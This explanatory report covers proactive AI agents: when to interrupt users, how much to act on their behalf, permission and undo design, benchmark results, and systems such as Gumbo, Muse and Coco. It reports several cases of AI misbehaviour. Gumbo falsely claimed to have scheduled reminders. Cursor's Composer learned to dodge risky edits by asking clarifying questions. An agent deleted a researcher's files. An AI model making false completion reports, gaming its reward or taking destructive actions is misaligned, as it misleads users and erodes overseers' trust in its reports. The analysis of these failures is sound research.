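Writing code may not be an especially bad time to interrupt someone. Pu and colleagues report that the largest group of disruptions, 18 of about 55, occurred while students were implementing planned code, but this stage also had the most interactions, 38% of the total. Its rate was about 4.7 disruptions per 100 interactions, slightly below the overall rate of 5.5. Debugging had a rate of about 1.5, while the remaining stages apart from refactoring, mainly designing, analysing and organising code, had a combined rate of nearly 11. These rates are rough because they include interactions that the students started themselves, but they suggest that an agent should be careful when someone is planning or organising code, as well as when they are writing it.

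In both studies, people took less time to interpret proactive help than help they had requested. In the student experiment, the average was about 19 seconds with the two proactive assistants and 34.5 seconds with the reactive one, but the students didn't finish their programs significantly sooner. In the field study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to proactive suggestions and 101.4 seconds to respond to requested ones. The requested suggestions more often contained example code that the developer had to adapt, while the proactive ones were mostly ready to apply. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably contributed to the difference, so the difference may have little to do with timing.

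Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, studied much shorter delays, those before code completions appear as a programmer types. Their system waits 0.8 to 1.4 seconds if the programmer is writing code and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds if the programmer is debugging. A language model classifies the activity once a minute. Within each range, the system waits less if the programmer has recently accepted many suggestions and longer if not, changing the delay by at most 0.1 seconds per minute.

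Nine developers used the system regularly in a two-month trial. They accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with an adaptive one. The share they rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. The three versions ran one after another, so some of the rise in acceptance could have come from growing experience with the tool or a change in the work. Most of the gain came from adding a delay, and with so few people, the three extra points are only weak evidence that adapting the delay helps.

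The acceptance rate measures precision, so it can't show how many useful suggestions the delay prevented. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) also aims to avoid unwanted suggestions, but it predicts from the programmer's behaviour whether to generate one at all. It cites a company where programmers accepted about a third of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. By comparison, a starting rate of 4.9% is very low and left a lot of room for improvement.

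### Waiting for a better moment

Gumbo's rule compares making an offer now with never making it, but the best choice is often to make it later. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.7 chance that the user wants a table, and the user is concentrating on the spreadsheet. With the earlier numbers, interrupting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.1. Staying silent has −0.7, so the rule favours interrupting, even though its expected utility is slightly negative. If the agent waits until the user saves the file and the penalty for a false alarm drops back to 3, the expected utility is 2.6.

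Waiting is risky only if the offer may lose its value. In this example, waiting is still better unless the offer has more than about an 80% chance of being useless by the next break. Dinner is several days away, so the agent can easily wait. Gumbo already uses its model to estimate how long each suggestion will stay useful, but the published rule doesn't include that estimate.

An agent that records events can detect many boundaries without a language model, such as when the user sends a message, saves a file, closes a document or ends a call. The best moment to offer to book Olmo may be right after the user sends "sounds good", before they return to the spreadsheet. If the agent takes too long to work out the user's intent, it should hold the offer until the next boundary. It also needs a deadline for making the offer, since a user who works on one spreadsheet all afternoon may not reach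 a boundary before the restaurant fills up.

Interrupting at a boundary in the user's work doesn't help if the message offers nothing useful. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the most common trigger for a message was the end of a block of code, but students ignored about half of the resulting messages. Many of these only acknowledged that the block was complete and asked whether the student needed anything else.

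Inactivity worked badly as a trigger because a pause alone is too ambiguous to justify an interruption. Pu and colleagues had expected that a student who stopped for 30 seconds would have a low mental workload or be stuck. The students said they were usually thinking through a design or a problem, and they preferred to try for themselves before getting help. Lumière also used pauses, but combined them with other evidence.

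People also differ in when they want help. Three of the students welcomed it straight after an error, but two didn't want it then because they feared it would cause more errors and make debugging harder. LookOut allowed for such differences by measuring how long each user spent on a message before opening the calendar. People spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut could delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Users could also set a fixed delay. Coco learns its timing from how the user responds to its offers.

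### Showing an offer quietly

An agent can also leave an offer on the screen for the user to look at when convenient. In one mode, whenever LookOut would otherwise have stepped in, it only put a red check mark on its icon in the corner of the screen. Users could hover over the icon to see what LookOut proposed, and click to accept.

Expected utility can show when a quiet notice is worth giving. Suppose a quiet notice about Olmo has a utility of −0.2 if it is unwanted, and the user sees it in time on half the occasions when it is wanted. A wanted notice then has an average utility of 2, halfway between 5 and −1. If an ordinary false alarm has a utility of −3, the quiet notice is better than both silence and interruption when the chance that the user wants help is between about 0.06 and 0.48. If the user is deep in the spreadsheet and a false alarm has a utility of −12, the upper limit rises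 to 0.80. A quiet notice is therefore a good default for doubtful offers, and for more confident ones when the user is busy. It would be a poor choice for urgent news, such as a train leaving in ten minutes, because the user might not see it in time.

The programming assistants use similar displays. An early version of the assistant in Fleet opened its chat panel automatically, which developers found intrusive. Kuo and colleagues replaced this with a small notice that appeared near the cursor or, after a commit, in the corner of the window. The panel then opened only if the developer agreed. The assistant that Chen and colleagues tested showed a one-sentence summary of each suggestion, which the user could expand.

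Even these displays can be annoying. One developer in the Fleet study complained about having to dismiss notices that weren't always necessary. In the student experiment, participants rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 with the reactive assistant, 4.6 with the ordinary proactive one and 3.8 with Codellaborator. Pu and colleagues credit Codellaborator's visible cursor and attached conversations with reducing disruption. However, the difference between the two proactive assistants wasn't statistically significant, and some students found the cursor distracting.

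## Suggesting, drafting or acting, and what the user can overrule

After an agent finds a good moment to step in, it has to decide how much to do. In the dinner example, it could ask whether the user wants a table at Olmo, fill in the booking form for the user to submit, book a table that the user can cancel for free, or pay in advance for a meal that the restaurant won't refund. Doing more saves the user more effort when the agent is right but causes more harm when it is wrong.

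### Four levels of help

The table gives these options invented numbers for their value if the agent is right and their harm if it is wrong.

| Level | What the agent does | Value if right | Harm if wrong | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Asks "Book Olmo for Saturday at 7?" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Draft | Fills in the form and waits | 4 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Reversible action | Books a table with free cancellation | 5 | 4 | 0.71 |
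| Irreversible action | Prepays for a set menu | 5.5 | 30 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how sure the agent has to be before it should choose that level over the one in the row above, or a suggestion over silence. Like the threshold for making an offer, this comes from comparing expected utilities. If going up a level adds *b* to the value and *h* to the harm, the chance that the agent is right must be above *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*). Going from a draft to a cancellable booking adds 1 to the value and 2.5 to the harm, so the threshold is 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71.

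The agent also has to be right about more things at the higher levels. A suggestion is useful if the user wants a table at all, because the user can correct the rest. A booking must also have the right day, time and number of people. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants a table, 95% sure of the day, 95% sure of the time and 90% sure that only two people are coming. If these are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.73. That is just high enough to justify a cancellable booking, but far too low for a prepaid one.

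A reversible action is safe only if the user notices it in time. The harm of 4 in the table assumes that the user spots and cancels an unwanted booking 80% of the time, for a harm of 1, and otherwise pays a no-show fee, for a harm of 16. If the user spots it only half the time, the expected harm rises to 8.5 and the certainty needed rises from 0.71 to 0.88. So the agent should announce the booking at once, with a cancel button and the deadline for using it.

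Each level also needs its own permission. To make a suggestion, the agent only needs permission to observe the chat. To prepare a draft, it needs permission to open the booking site and use the user's name and phone number. For a cancellable booking, the user could give standing permission with a price limit. Before a prepaid booking, the agent should get approval for the exact restaurant, time and price. Standing permission to book restaurants doesn't show that the user wants a table this Saturday, so the agent still needs to be certain of that before it books.

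Even with the user's permission, an agent may not be allowed to make a booking. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, booking platforms including the restaurant reservation service Resy have told customers not to use automated agents on them. If Olmo took bookings through such a platform, the agent could only offer a suggestion or a link.

### What Gumbo did for five people

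Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on GUM, carries out a suggestion only if it can do so without irreversible side effects, then shows the user the result. For the wedding, it could search for suit rentals but not order a suit. It can also run code, search the user's files and operate the computer, but these tools are off until the user turns them on. The team left computer operation off in its study because it was too slow and unreliable, so Gumbo mostly produced plans, outlines and search results.

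Five people used Gumbo for four days, after its silent first day. They rated 25% of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and judged that another 20.69% were on the right track but failed in execution. That second percentage matches 6 out of 29 or 24 out of 116, so the study probably covered few suggestions. The participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did, which may have made them more forgiving.

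Still, every participant was excited about at least one suggestion. For one who was about to move across the country, Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date to make a schedule. It accounted for the budget and the roommate, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. It wrote another participant a guide to turning on Gmail notifications, which they had never managed to do. These are drafts and advice, so the user could check them before acting.

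The weaker suggestions were often too late or too ambitious. Gumbo sometimes offered to do something the user was finishing or had already done. All five participants felt that it often attempted things it couldn't do. One participant had been putting off listening to a podcast that an advisor had recommended. Gumbo produced an outline linking the podcast to the participant's research without having listened to it, and the participant called the connections "total garbage".

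In the most worrying failure, Gumbo told one participant that it had "scheduled reminders" so that he could discreetly watch a basketball game during work hours, but it had no access to the notification system and had scheduled nothing. A false claim like this can be worse for the user than silence, because someone who believes a reminder is set or a table is booked stops thinking about it. An agent should therefore check the result before reporting that a task is done, for example by looking for the confirmation from Olmo.

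### Right action, wrong details

*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out a complete phone action from a user's situation. The benchmark has 3,660 test cases in 14 kinds of situation. Each gives the model a user profile, the state of the phone, outside facts such as the time and weather, and the user's recent activity, as either text or screenshots. The model must either call functions from a list of 63 or do nothing. A judge model counts the response as a success only if it would have the same effect as one of up to three accepted answers, so a booking for the wrong day would fail.

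Language models wrote the profiles and proposed the intents, and 30 trained reviewers checked them. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model acts on a plausible intent, which may differ from what a real phone owner would want.

In the original tests, GPT-5 succeeded in 11.37% of cases and o1 in 17.02%. A small Qwen model that the team fine-tuned for the task reached 20.82%. False alarms were common. GPT-5 acted in 39% of the cases that called for no action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75%.

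In June 2026, Ding and colleagues tested newer models on the same benchmark, along with their own two-stage system, which first decides whether to help and then works out how. The table gives their results in percent. "Right functions" means the model chose the correct functions in the correct order, even if it got the details wrong.

| Model | Screenshots: right functions | Screenshots: full success | Text: right functions | Text: full success | False alarms |
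|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.34 | 18.40 | 55.09 | 49.02 | 23.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.23 | 15.83 | 55.91 | 48.69 | 26.11 |
| o3 | 39.63 | 17.25 | 51.31 | 44.53 | 31.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.94 | 9.33 | 33.97 | 26.75 | 61.11 |
| Two-stage system | 40.83 | 17.19 | 69.20 | 65.15 | 7.21 |

Models that chose the right functions usually got the details right too when they worked from text, but with screenshots all five models got them right less than half the time. An agent working from screenshots might correctly decide to book a table but book it for the wrong day. Some of the gap may come from the test cases, because the text and screenshot cases are different and a model wrote the text ones. Still, the gap is a good reason for an agent that relies on screenshots to prepare drafts instead of acting, and to use text from the accessibility interface where it can.

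The two-stage system also failed on screenshots by doing too little. In 34.8% of those cases it stayed silent when it should have helped, and in 24.1% it chose the wrong function.

Kong and colleagues found that writing a suggestion before acting can make an agent more cautious. When they trained the Qwen model to output only function calls, it acted in 93% of the cases that called for no action. When they trained it to write a suggestion for the user before the function calls, that rate fell to 14%. Having it also reason before the suggestion cut the rate to 2%, but its success rate dropped from 20.82% to 8.02%. These results come from one small model, but the suggestion is worth writing anyway because the agent can show it to the user before acting.

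### Real wishes on real phones

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected real intents from 95 Android users in mainland China. For a month, the participants wrote down what they were about to do on their phones and then recorded themselves doing it. The dataset has 21,437 recordings across 506 apps.

In the suggestion test, a model had to predict the user's intent from a profile, the time, the type of location and up to 20 earlier intents. The best general model, Qwen-QVQ-Max, succeeded in 12.8% of cases, while human judges who didn't know the users succeeded in 30.3%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the dataset raised its score from 3.1% to 26.0%. The low human score suggests that much of the failure comes from missing information. For example, nobody could predict the dinner at Olmo from a list of past tasks if the friend had only just proposed it.

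The main test included no screenshots. Models did better when they also received the first few screens of the activity, but by then the user has opened the right app and the agent can save them less work.

A second test gave agents the user's real intent and had them carry it out on a physical phone. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, completed 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 9.5% for the best general model. General models often identified what to press but gave the wrong position on the screen. If prediction and execution failed independently, an agent that combined UI-TARS with the predictor that was right 26.0% of the time would correctly predict and complete about 10% of tasks. These models date from 2025, so current agents probably do better.

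Agents that hadn't trained on the dataset also didn't adapt to how each person liked to do things. Yang and colleagues found that an agent's actions were about as similar to those of someone from a different age group as to the user's own, even though the agent had received an example of the user doing a similar task. Before fine-tuning on the full dataset, the small Qwen model's actions were 0.95 times as similar to the user's own as to the other person's. Afterward they were 1.42 times as similar, but the model completed only 15.5% of tasks. An agent that books Olmo through an app may get the right table in a way that a user who always phones restaurants dislikes.

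### Asking for what is missing

An agent that lacks a detail can work it out, ask for it, or carry on and leave the user to notice. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures how often agents do each across 100 tasks. Each task is a conversation of several turns with one of five simulated users, who include a law trainee and a pharmacist. The tasks usually begin with a vague request and don't involve watching a screen, so the benchmark tests initiative during a task rather than the decision to start one.

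The tasks contain 524 hidden requirements, such as a file format that the user chose weeks earlier. An agent gets credit if it meets a requirement unprompted or asks a question that draws it out. It gets none if the simulated user has to volunteer the information:

proactivity = (requirements met unprompted + requirements drawn out by a question) ÷ all hidden requirements

A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4, and completeness from 52.1% for Seed2.0 Pro to 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

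The models' main failure was doing the stated job and leaving the user to raise everything else. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity but a completeness of 61.6%, so it could do much of the work once told what was missing. On legal handover tasks, the models averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document but often failed to mention missing materials or follow-up work.

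Earlier conversations helped agents anticipate requirements. Removing related sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5. This supports keeping a lasting model of the user, at least for work that builds on earlier decisions.

The scoring has two weaknesses. GPT-5.4 simulated the users and graded the open-ended work while it was itself being tested, which could have favoured it, although audits by experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements. The proactivity score also does not penalise needless questions. An agent could ask about the day, the time, the number of guests and the preferred table, take longer than a phone call to the restaurant, and still score perfectly on the Olmo booking.

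### Muse and the assistants that don't watch the screen

The consumer assistants of 2026 do more for the user than Gumbo does. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta announced Muse on September 8. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on a separate virtual computer in the company's cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can fill in forms, send emails, make purchases and negotiate. It can also make suggestions unprompted, such as a grocery list based on a recipe video the user saved on Instagram.

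Muse is modelled on the open-source agent OpenClaw and can connect to email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. It gets information about the user from these connections and from conversations. Meta's announcement doesn't describe it as watching the user's own screen. If the friend proposed dinner in an app that the user hadn't connected, Muse would have no information about Olmo unless the user mentioned it.

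Muse's rivals Dots and Instinct also rely on connected email and calendars, according to Siegler. Gumbo and Coco do watch the screen, but they are research systems. The assistant Altman described is still a plan, and most uses of Computer History begin with a request. Gumbo's results therefore can't show how well Muse works, and praise for Muse is not evidence that an agent needs to watch the screen.

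Muse can give several levels of help on one task. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff writes that Muse found an important email he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it. He could correct the draft before Muse sent it, which can't be undone. His account is one enthusiastic review, so it can't show how often Muse picks the wrong message or writes a bad reply.

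### What the user can overrule

Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when necessary. A separate check is sensible because the model that made a mistake shouldn't be the only one to judge whether an action is safe.

Asking for permission works less well the more often an agent does it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and looked less closely at each one as the requests accumulated. The high approval rate could mean that most requests were fine, but users who rejected 7% at random would still approve about 93% of the harmful ones. Agents should therefore ask only about actions that matter and state the details, because "Pay €120 for two at Olmo on Saturday,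 no refund?" is easier to judge than "Allow this action?"

Undo requires less attention from the user, who can fix a mistake after noticing it. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link offers no-fee returns on eligible purchases, which moves some purchases from the irreversible level to the reversible one. This doesn't help with a sent email or a dinner that the restaurant won't refund. The Next Web mentions a Meta researcher whose experiment with an agent ended with deleted files. That mistake would have been much less serious if the agent had moved the files to a recoverable folder.

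Meta says Muse shows a complete list of what it has done and what it plans to do. The planned actions are more useful because the user can still stop them. The list of past actions is reliable only if it comes from confirmed results. If Gumbo had built such a list from its own messages, it would have included reminders it never set.

Users may also want to correct what the agent has inferred about them. Gumbo has a page where they can read, edit, delete and add propositions. The five participants disagreed about how much they wanted to see. One found a proposition about work stress validating, another found some propositions judgmental, and a third said of propositions about ability, even true ones, "I'd hide [them], honestly". The two people who wanted to keep Gumbo after the study also wanted changes to how it displayed propositions. Hiding the unflattering ones would be more pleasant,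 but users couldn't then correct them. One solution would be to hide them by default and show the relevant ones next to a suggestion when the user asks why it appeared.

Shaikh and colleagues report how people reacted to the propositions but didn't test whether corrections led to better suggestions. If a user deletes the belief "is short of money" and the same bank balance appears on the screen the next day, the agent could infer it again unless it has stored the correction as a lasting instruction. Muse lets users tell it to "forget" particular things, but it could learn them again if the information remains in a connected app.

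Excluding an app can mean that the agent doesn't record it or that the agent doesn't offer help while the user is in it. Computer History's lists prevent recording. Ding and colleagues recommend letting users turn off proactive help, everywhere or in particular apps, without losing ordinary help on request. Someone who hates interruptions in the spreadsheet could turn off offers there and still let the agent learn from it. To keep the chat private, the user needs to exclude it from the record and will then get no help with Olmo.

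A pause button helps in unexpected situations only if the user remembers to press it, and two study participants sometimes forgot that Gumbo was running. Limits by type of task need less vigilance because the user can set them once. Muse lets users choose whether it can only read their email or also send messages, and The Next Web reports that Muse's permissions can expire after a set time. Ding and colleagues also suggest daily limits on offers and no suggestions during chosen activities. A first-time user is safest starting with suggestions and drafts, then allowing actions one type at a time after checking that the drafts are right.

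### Help that steers

An agent that anticipates what people want can change what they do. Suppose a user left alone would choose the restaurant Olmo for 60% of dinners out. If an agent always suggests Olmo, and the user accepts half of the suggestions without thinking and otherwise chooses as before, the share of dinners at Olmo rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. The record then shows a stronger preference than the user has, so the agent becomes more confident in suggesting Olmo. The agent could reduce this effect by giving more weight to choices the user made before seeing any suggestion.

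It can be hard to tell whether Gumbo's recommendations help users discover new things or narrow what they see. While one participant watched live streams, Gumbo detected which game characters they lingered on and suggested other streamers who played the same characters. The participant explored the suggestions and watched. The streamers were new, but they offered more of what the participant already liked.

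An agent may also take over work that helps people think. One participant usually responded to a new idea by outlining how it related to their research. Gumbo detected the habit and wrote the outline first, which delighted the participant. This saved time, but writing the outline may have been how they came to understand the idea. By contrast, the participant with the bad podcast outline was prompted by the suggestion to finally listen to the podcast, then worked on it for hours. They said they "almost prefer this" because it left all the thinking to them.

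The best reply to these worries is that a good agent can learn which parts of a task to leave to the user. Another participant enjoyed planning trips, and the GUM contained a proposition to that effect. Gumbo could have written a full travel plan, but it offered only some ideas for changing a honeymoon schedule. The participant liked that it "didn't try to redo the whole thing".

This is only one case, and it depended on the GUM's belief being correct. Someone who spends two hours comparing hotels may love planning or may want it to be over, and the screen would look much the same. When the agent can't tell which, offering a few ideas is a good default because the user can still ask for a complete plan. People also have reasons other than enjoyment to do a task themselves. For example, a student who dislikes debugging may still need the practice.

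Like LongNAP, Gumbo could end up helping people procrastinate. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a student who cancels meetings with an advisor to make more ice cream. The record can show how often a student procrastinates, but not whether they want help stopping. Users should be able to state such goals directly, and the agent should give them more weight than its own inferences.

### Whose interests the agent serves

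The rule for making offers assumes that the benefits and harms are the user's. If a restaurant paid the agent's supplier for each booking, the supplier could add that payment to the benefit. In the earlier example, the threshold for offering to book Olmo was 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. A commission worth 6 would lower it to 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20. The user would receive more offers, with no sign that the commission had affected the decision. The commission could also determine which restaurant the agent suggests.

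An employer's interests can conflict with the user's in other ways. Gumbo tried to help someone watch a basketball game at work, which an agent serving the employer might have discouraged or reported. Gumbo also correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job. A personal agent could use this to suggest job openings, whereas an employer might use it to decide whom to promote. An employer's agent should therefore make clear who sets its goals and who can read its user model. A worker might also reasonably keep a separate agent for personal matters.

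Shaikh and colleagues strongly recommend that people keep their GUMs on their own computers or personal infrastructure, partly because others could use these models for advertising, persuasion or surveillance. That would keep the models away from outsiders by default, but whoever writes the software could still make its suggestions favor certain shops.

Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, says that Muse doesn't share users' conversations or the data on their virtual computers with its advertising systems. The Next Web points out that Meta could revoke this policy. Meta plans to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual computer with a key only the user holds. If the encryption works as described, Meta couldn't use that data for advertising even after changing its policy. Muse could still favour particular merchants, however, and Meta made no promise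 in its announcement about how Muse chooses them.

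## Learning from how the user responds

How sure an agent should be before making an offer depends on how much the user minds false alarms, and people differ too much for one setting to suit everyone. When 20 people tried the agent in *ProAgent* (2025), the value of its help varied with their preferences. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), Xuan, Wu and colleagues list five ways people's wishes differ: when they accept an interruption, which tasks matter to them, how much control they keep, how they like an offer worded, and how all of this changes with the situation. One user may want the agent to book Olmo without asking, while another may want just a reminder, sent only after work.

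In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed rule, such as offering help after 30 seconds of inactivity, will also often misfire because a sign of struggle in one person may be normal in another. They had 32 people answer factual questions while a system tracked their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin, which changes with arousal. The system learned each person's own signs of difficulty and offered explanations when they appeared. Help timed this way raised the share of correct answers to 62%, compared with 41% when help came at random or deliberately wrong moments. Few people would wear a skin sensor for everyday computer work, but the comparison shows how much timing can matter.

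What users say they want only partly predicts what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people repeatedly choose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. The effort of writing the email strongly affected their choices and its urgency had no measurable effect, yet they ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and a rule based on behaviour predicted 61.3%. The gap is small, and people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so their answers were still somewhat informative. Settings are a reasonable starting point, and the agent can adjust them based on what the user does.

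### One judge for everyone

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, trained a model to predict whether people would accept a suggested task. They had nine language models suggest tasks in response to events such as typing, browsing or receiving an email. Three people then judged each suggestion, and the majority decided the outcome. They could accept the suggestion, reject it, or reject every suggestion for that event because no help was needed.

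The team used 1,640 of these judgements to fine-tune a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a reward model, which scores the output of other models. On another 120 judgements, it reached an F1 of 91.8%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did badly because it accepted every offer of help made when the user needed none. A general model can therefore be a poor substitute for a user's own judgement.

Feedback from the reward model made other models suggest help less often. When GPT-4o could revise its draft suggestion after seeing the reward model's verdict, its precision rose from 48% to 55%, but its recall fell from 98% to 57%. The reward model also learned the majority's preferences, so if two of the three judges disliked an offer to book Olmo, it learned to reject such offers even for users who would have agreed with the third judge.

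### What counts as a yes or a no

Coco, the desktop agent that Shao and colleagues built, learns from one user at a time. When its observing model decides to help, a small pop-up appears with a short description and a button labelled "Help me with this". Coco counts a click as acceptance, and counts closing the pop-up or ignoring it until it disappears as rejection.

These signals require no extra work from the user, but they are ambiguous. A user who doesn't respond to a suggestion may be away from the computer rather than rejecting it. A click is also weak evidence that the help was good, because the user sees the full suggestion only after clicking. Coco therefore also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

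Even when a user reads a suggestion before accepting it, the acceptance can be a misleading signal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximize the acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code. A desktop agent could similarly check whether the user sent the reply it drafted or deleted most of it.

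### When silence is never punished

Coco creates a training example from each user response. The example keeps Coco's original decision if the user accepted the offer, and changes it to staying silent if the user rejected the offer. With only these examples, every correction would push the agent towards silence. A quieter agent would also receive fewer responses, so it would have fewer chances to discover that the user did want help.

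The code editor Cursor shows both the appeal and the danger of such training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward for code suggestions: 0.75 if the programmer accepts, −0.25 if they reject, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. With these values and no penalty for a missed need, the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above Horvitz's threshold, which is 25%. The new model, trained with a more complicated version of this reward, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

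In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar incentive problem with Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The reward didn't penalise the agent for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Coco counters learned silence in two ways. If the user asks for help when the observing model had detected no need, Coco counts that as a missed need. It also searches past activity for signs of needs the user never mentioned, such as a repeated operation, a long struggle, or a later visit to another AI tool.

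Suppose the user copies figures from emailed receipts into the budget spreadsheet one at a time. The model first searches the whole timeline for a broad, reusable opportunity, in this case "transfer receipts into the budget", and must cite at least three observations as evidence. It then looks for the earliest moment when Coco was silent but could already have inferred the need. If the model's confidence is at least 0.75, that moment becomes an example of when to help.

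The search is a sensible remedy, but it relies on the same model that missed the need. The user may also like copying the receipts by hand to keep track of spending. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds possible opportunities, which later responses can confirm or correct. The search would probably never find the dinner at Olmo, because it is prompted to look for recurring workflows and a single booking is too narrow.

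### Rewriting instructions or adjusting the model

Coco can use the examples to rewrite its instructions. It starts with an empty list of rules about the user and works through the examples in batches of eight, using the current list to predict whether each moment calls for help. A language model then compares the mistakes with a few correct predictions and proposes lessons, which another prompt turns into changes to the list. For instance, Coco might replace "offer help with restaurants" with "offer to book restaurants only after the user has agreed to a time". The list can hold up to 50 rules.

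The alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adjusts the model itself. A model's weights are numbers arranged in large grids. LoRA leaves each grid *W* unchanged, trains two much narrower grids, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *BA*

Here *s* is a fixed scale. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At Coco's setting, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. This smaller count makes training feasible on a home computer. Deleting the add-on restores the original model.

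An advantage of written rules is that users can read them. Coco's interface shows each proposed preference with the examples it is based on, and the user can keep, edit or reject it. A LoRA add-on might pick up patterns that are hard to put into words, but nobody can inspect it to find the rule about restaurants.

### Four simulated users

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark called OSWorld-Persona to test both methods without recording real people. They took recordings of 108 long computer tasks and invented four personas with different attitudes toward help. A model, Kimi-K2.6, described the activity on the screen, then predicted whether each persona would want help at that moment. The team kept a label only if two more runs produced the same one, and people reviewed the positive labels. The labels therefore reflect one model's predictions of what such users would want.

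The main measure is macro F1, the average of the four personas' F1 scores. The three models tested scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation, and between 0.35 and 0.48 with the better adaptation method for each. The best result came from the small model Qwen-3.5-9B with rewritten instructions, but its false alarms also rose, from 4.7% to 24.9% of the moments when a persona wanted no help.

The table shows Qwen-3.5-9B's F1 for each persona. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the F1 of a rule that offers help at every moment.

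| Persona | Moments when help is wanted | Before | Rewritten instructions | LoRA | Always offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first: hands over repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Eager hands-on: delegates whole sub-tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Learning-oriented: wants guidance when stuck | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Reserved drafts: wants occasional drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
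| Average | – | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the two personas who wanted the most help, and always offering help would have scored higher than Coco for both. Adaptation changed little for the other two personas.

Shao and colleagues argue that Coco did not simply step in more often, because its precision and accuracy also rose. With rewritten instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B's average precision rose from 0.42 to 0.48 and its accuracy from 65% to 78%. But an agent that always offered help to the eager persona and never to the other three would be 81% accurate, higher than any adapted model in the test. That agent would have learned how often each persona wants help, but not when. Coco does choose moments better than chance, since random offers would have an average precision of 0.35, but it had most of that skill before adapting. The benchmark therefore shows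 that Coco can learn roughly how much help a user wants, but gives much weaker evidence that it learns when to offer it.

It also leaves the hardest part of the method, the search for missed needs, untested. During training, Coco received a label for every moment, including those when it had wrongly stayed silent, but a real user's clicks don't provide such labels.

### A week with ten people

In the test with real users, ten people used Coco with rewritten instructions for one week during their ordinary computer work. The researchers stopped users from editing the learned preferences, so any change in the rules came from Coco. A thumbs-up counted as a wanted offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 calculated from these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. The six people who got no helpful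 offers on the first day all received some later.

This is promising because the users judged offers about their own work. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from Coco's learning rather than from repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or had a user profile, and others used one with no personal information. Changes in how useful and competent the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, whichever version people had. Advice chats differ from desktop pop-ups, but a version of Coco that never updated its rules might also have earned better ratings by the end of the week.

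The count of missed needs is another weakness, as Shao and colleagues note, because people may want help without asking for it. F1 could therefore rise just because a user stops asking. Suppose on the first day a user gives one thumbs-up, dismisses four offers and makes four requests. F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 4 + 4), or 0.20. If the user later gives up asking and nothing else changes, F1 rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33, although Coco is no more helpful.

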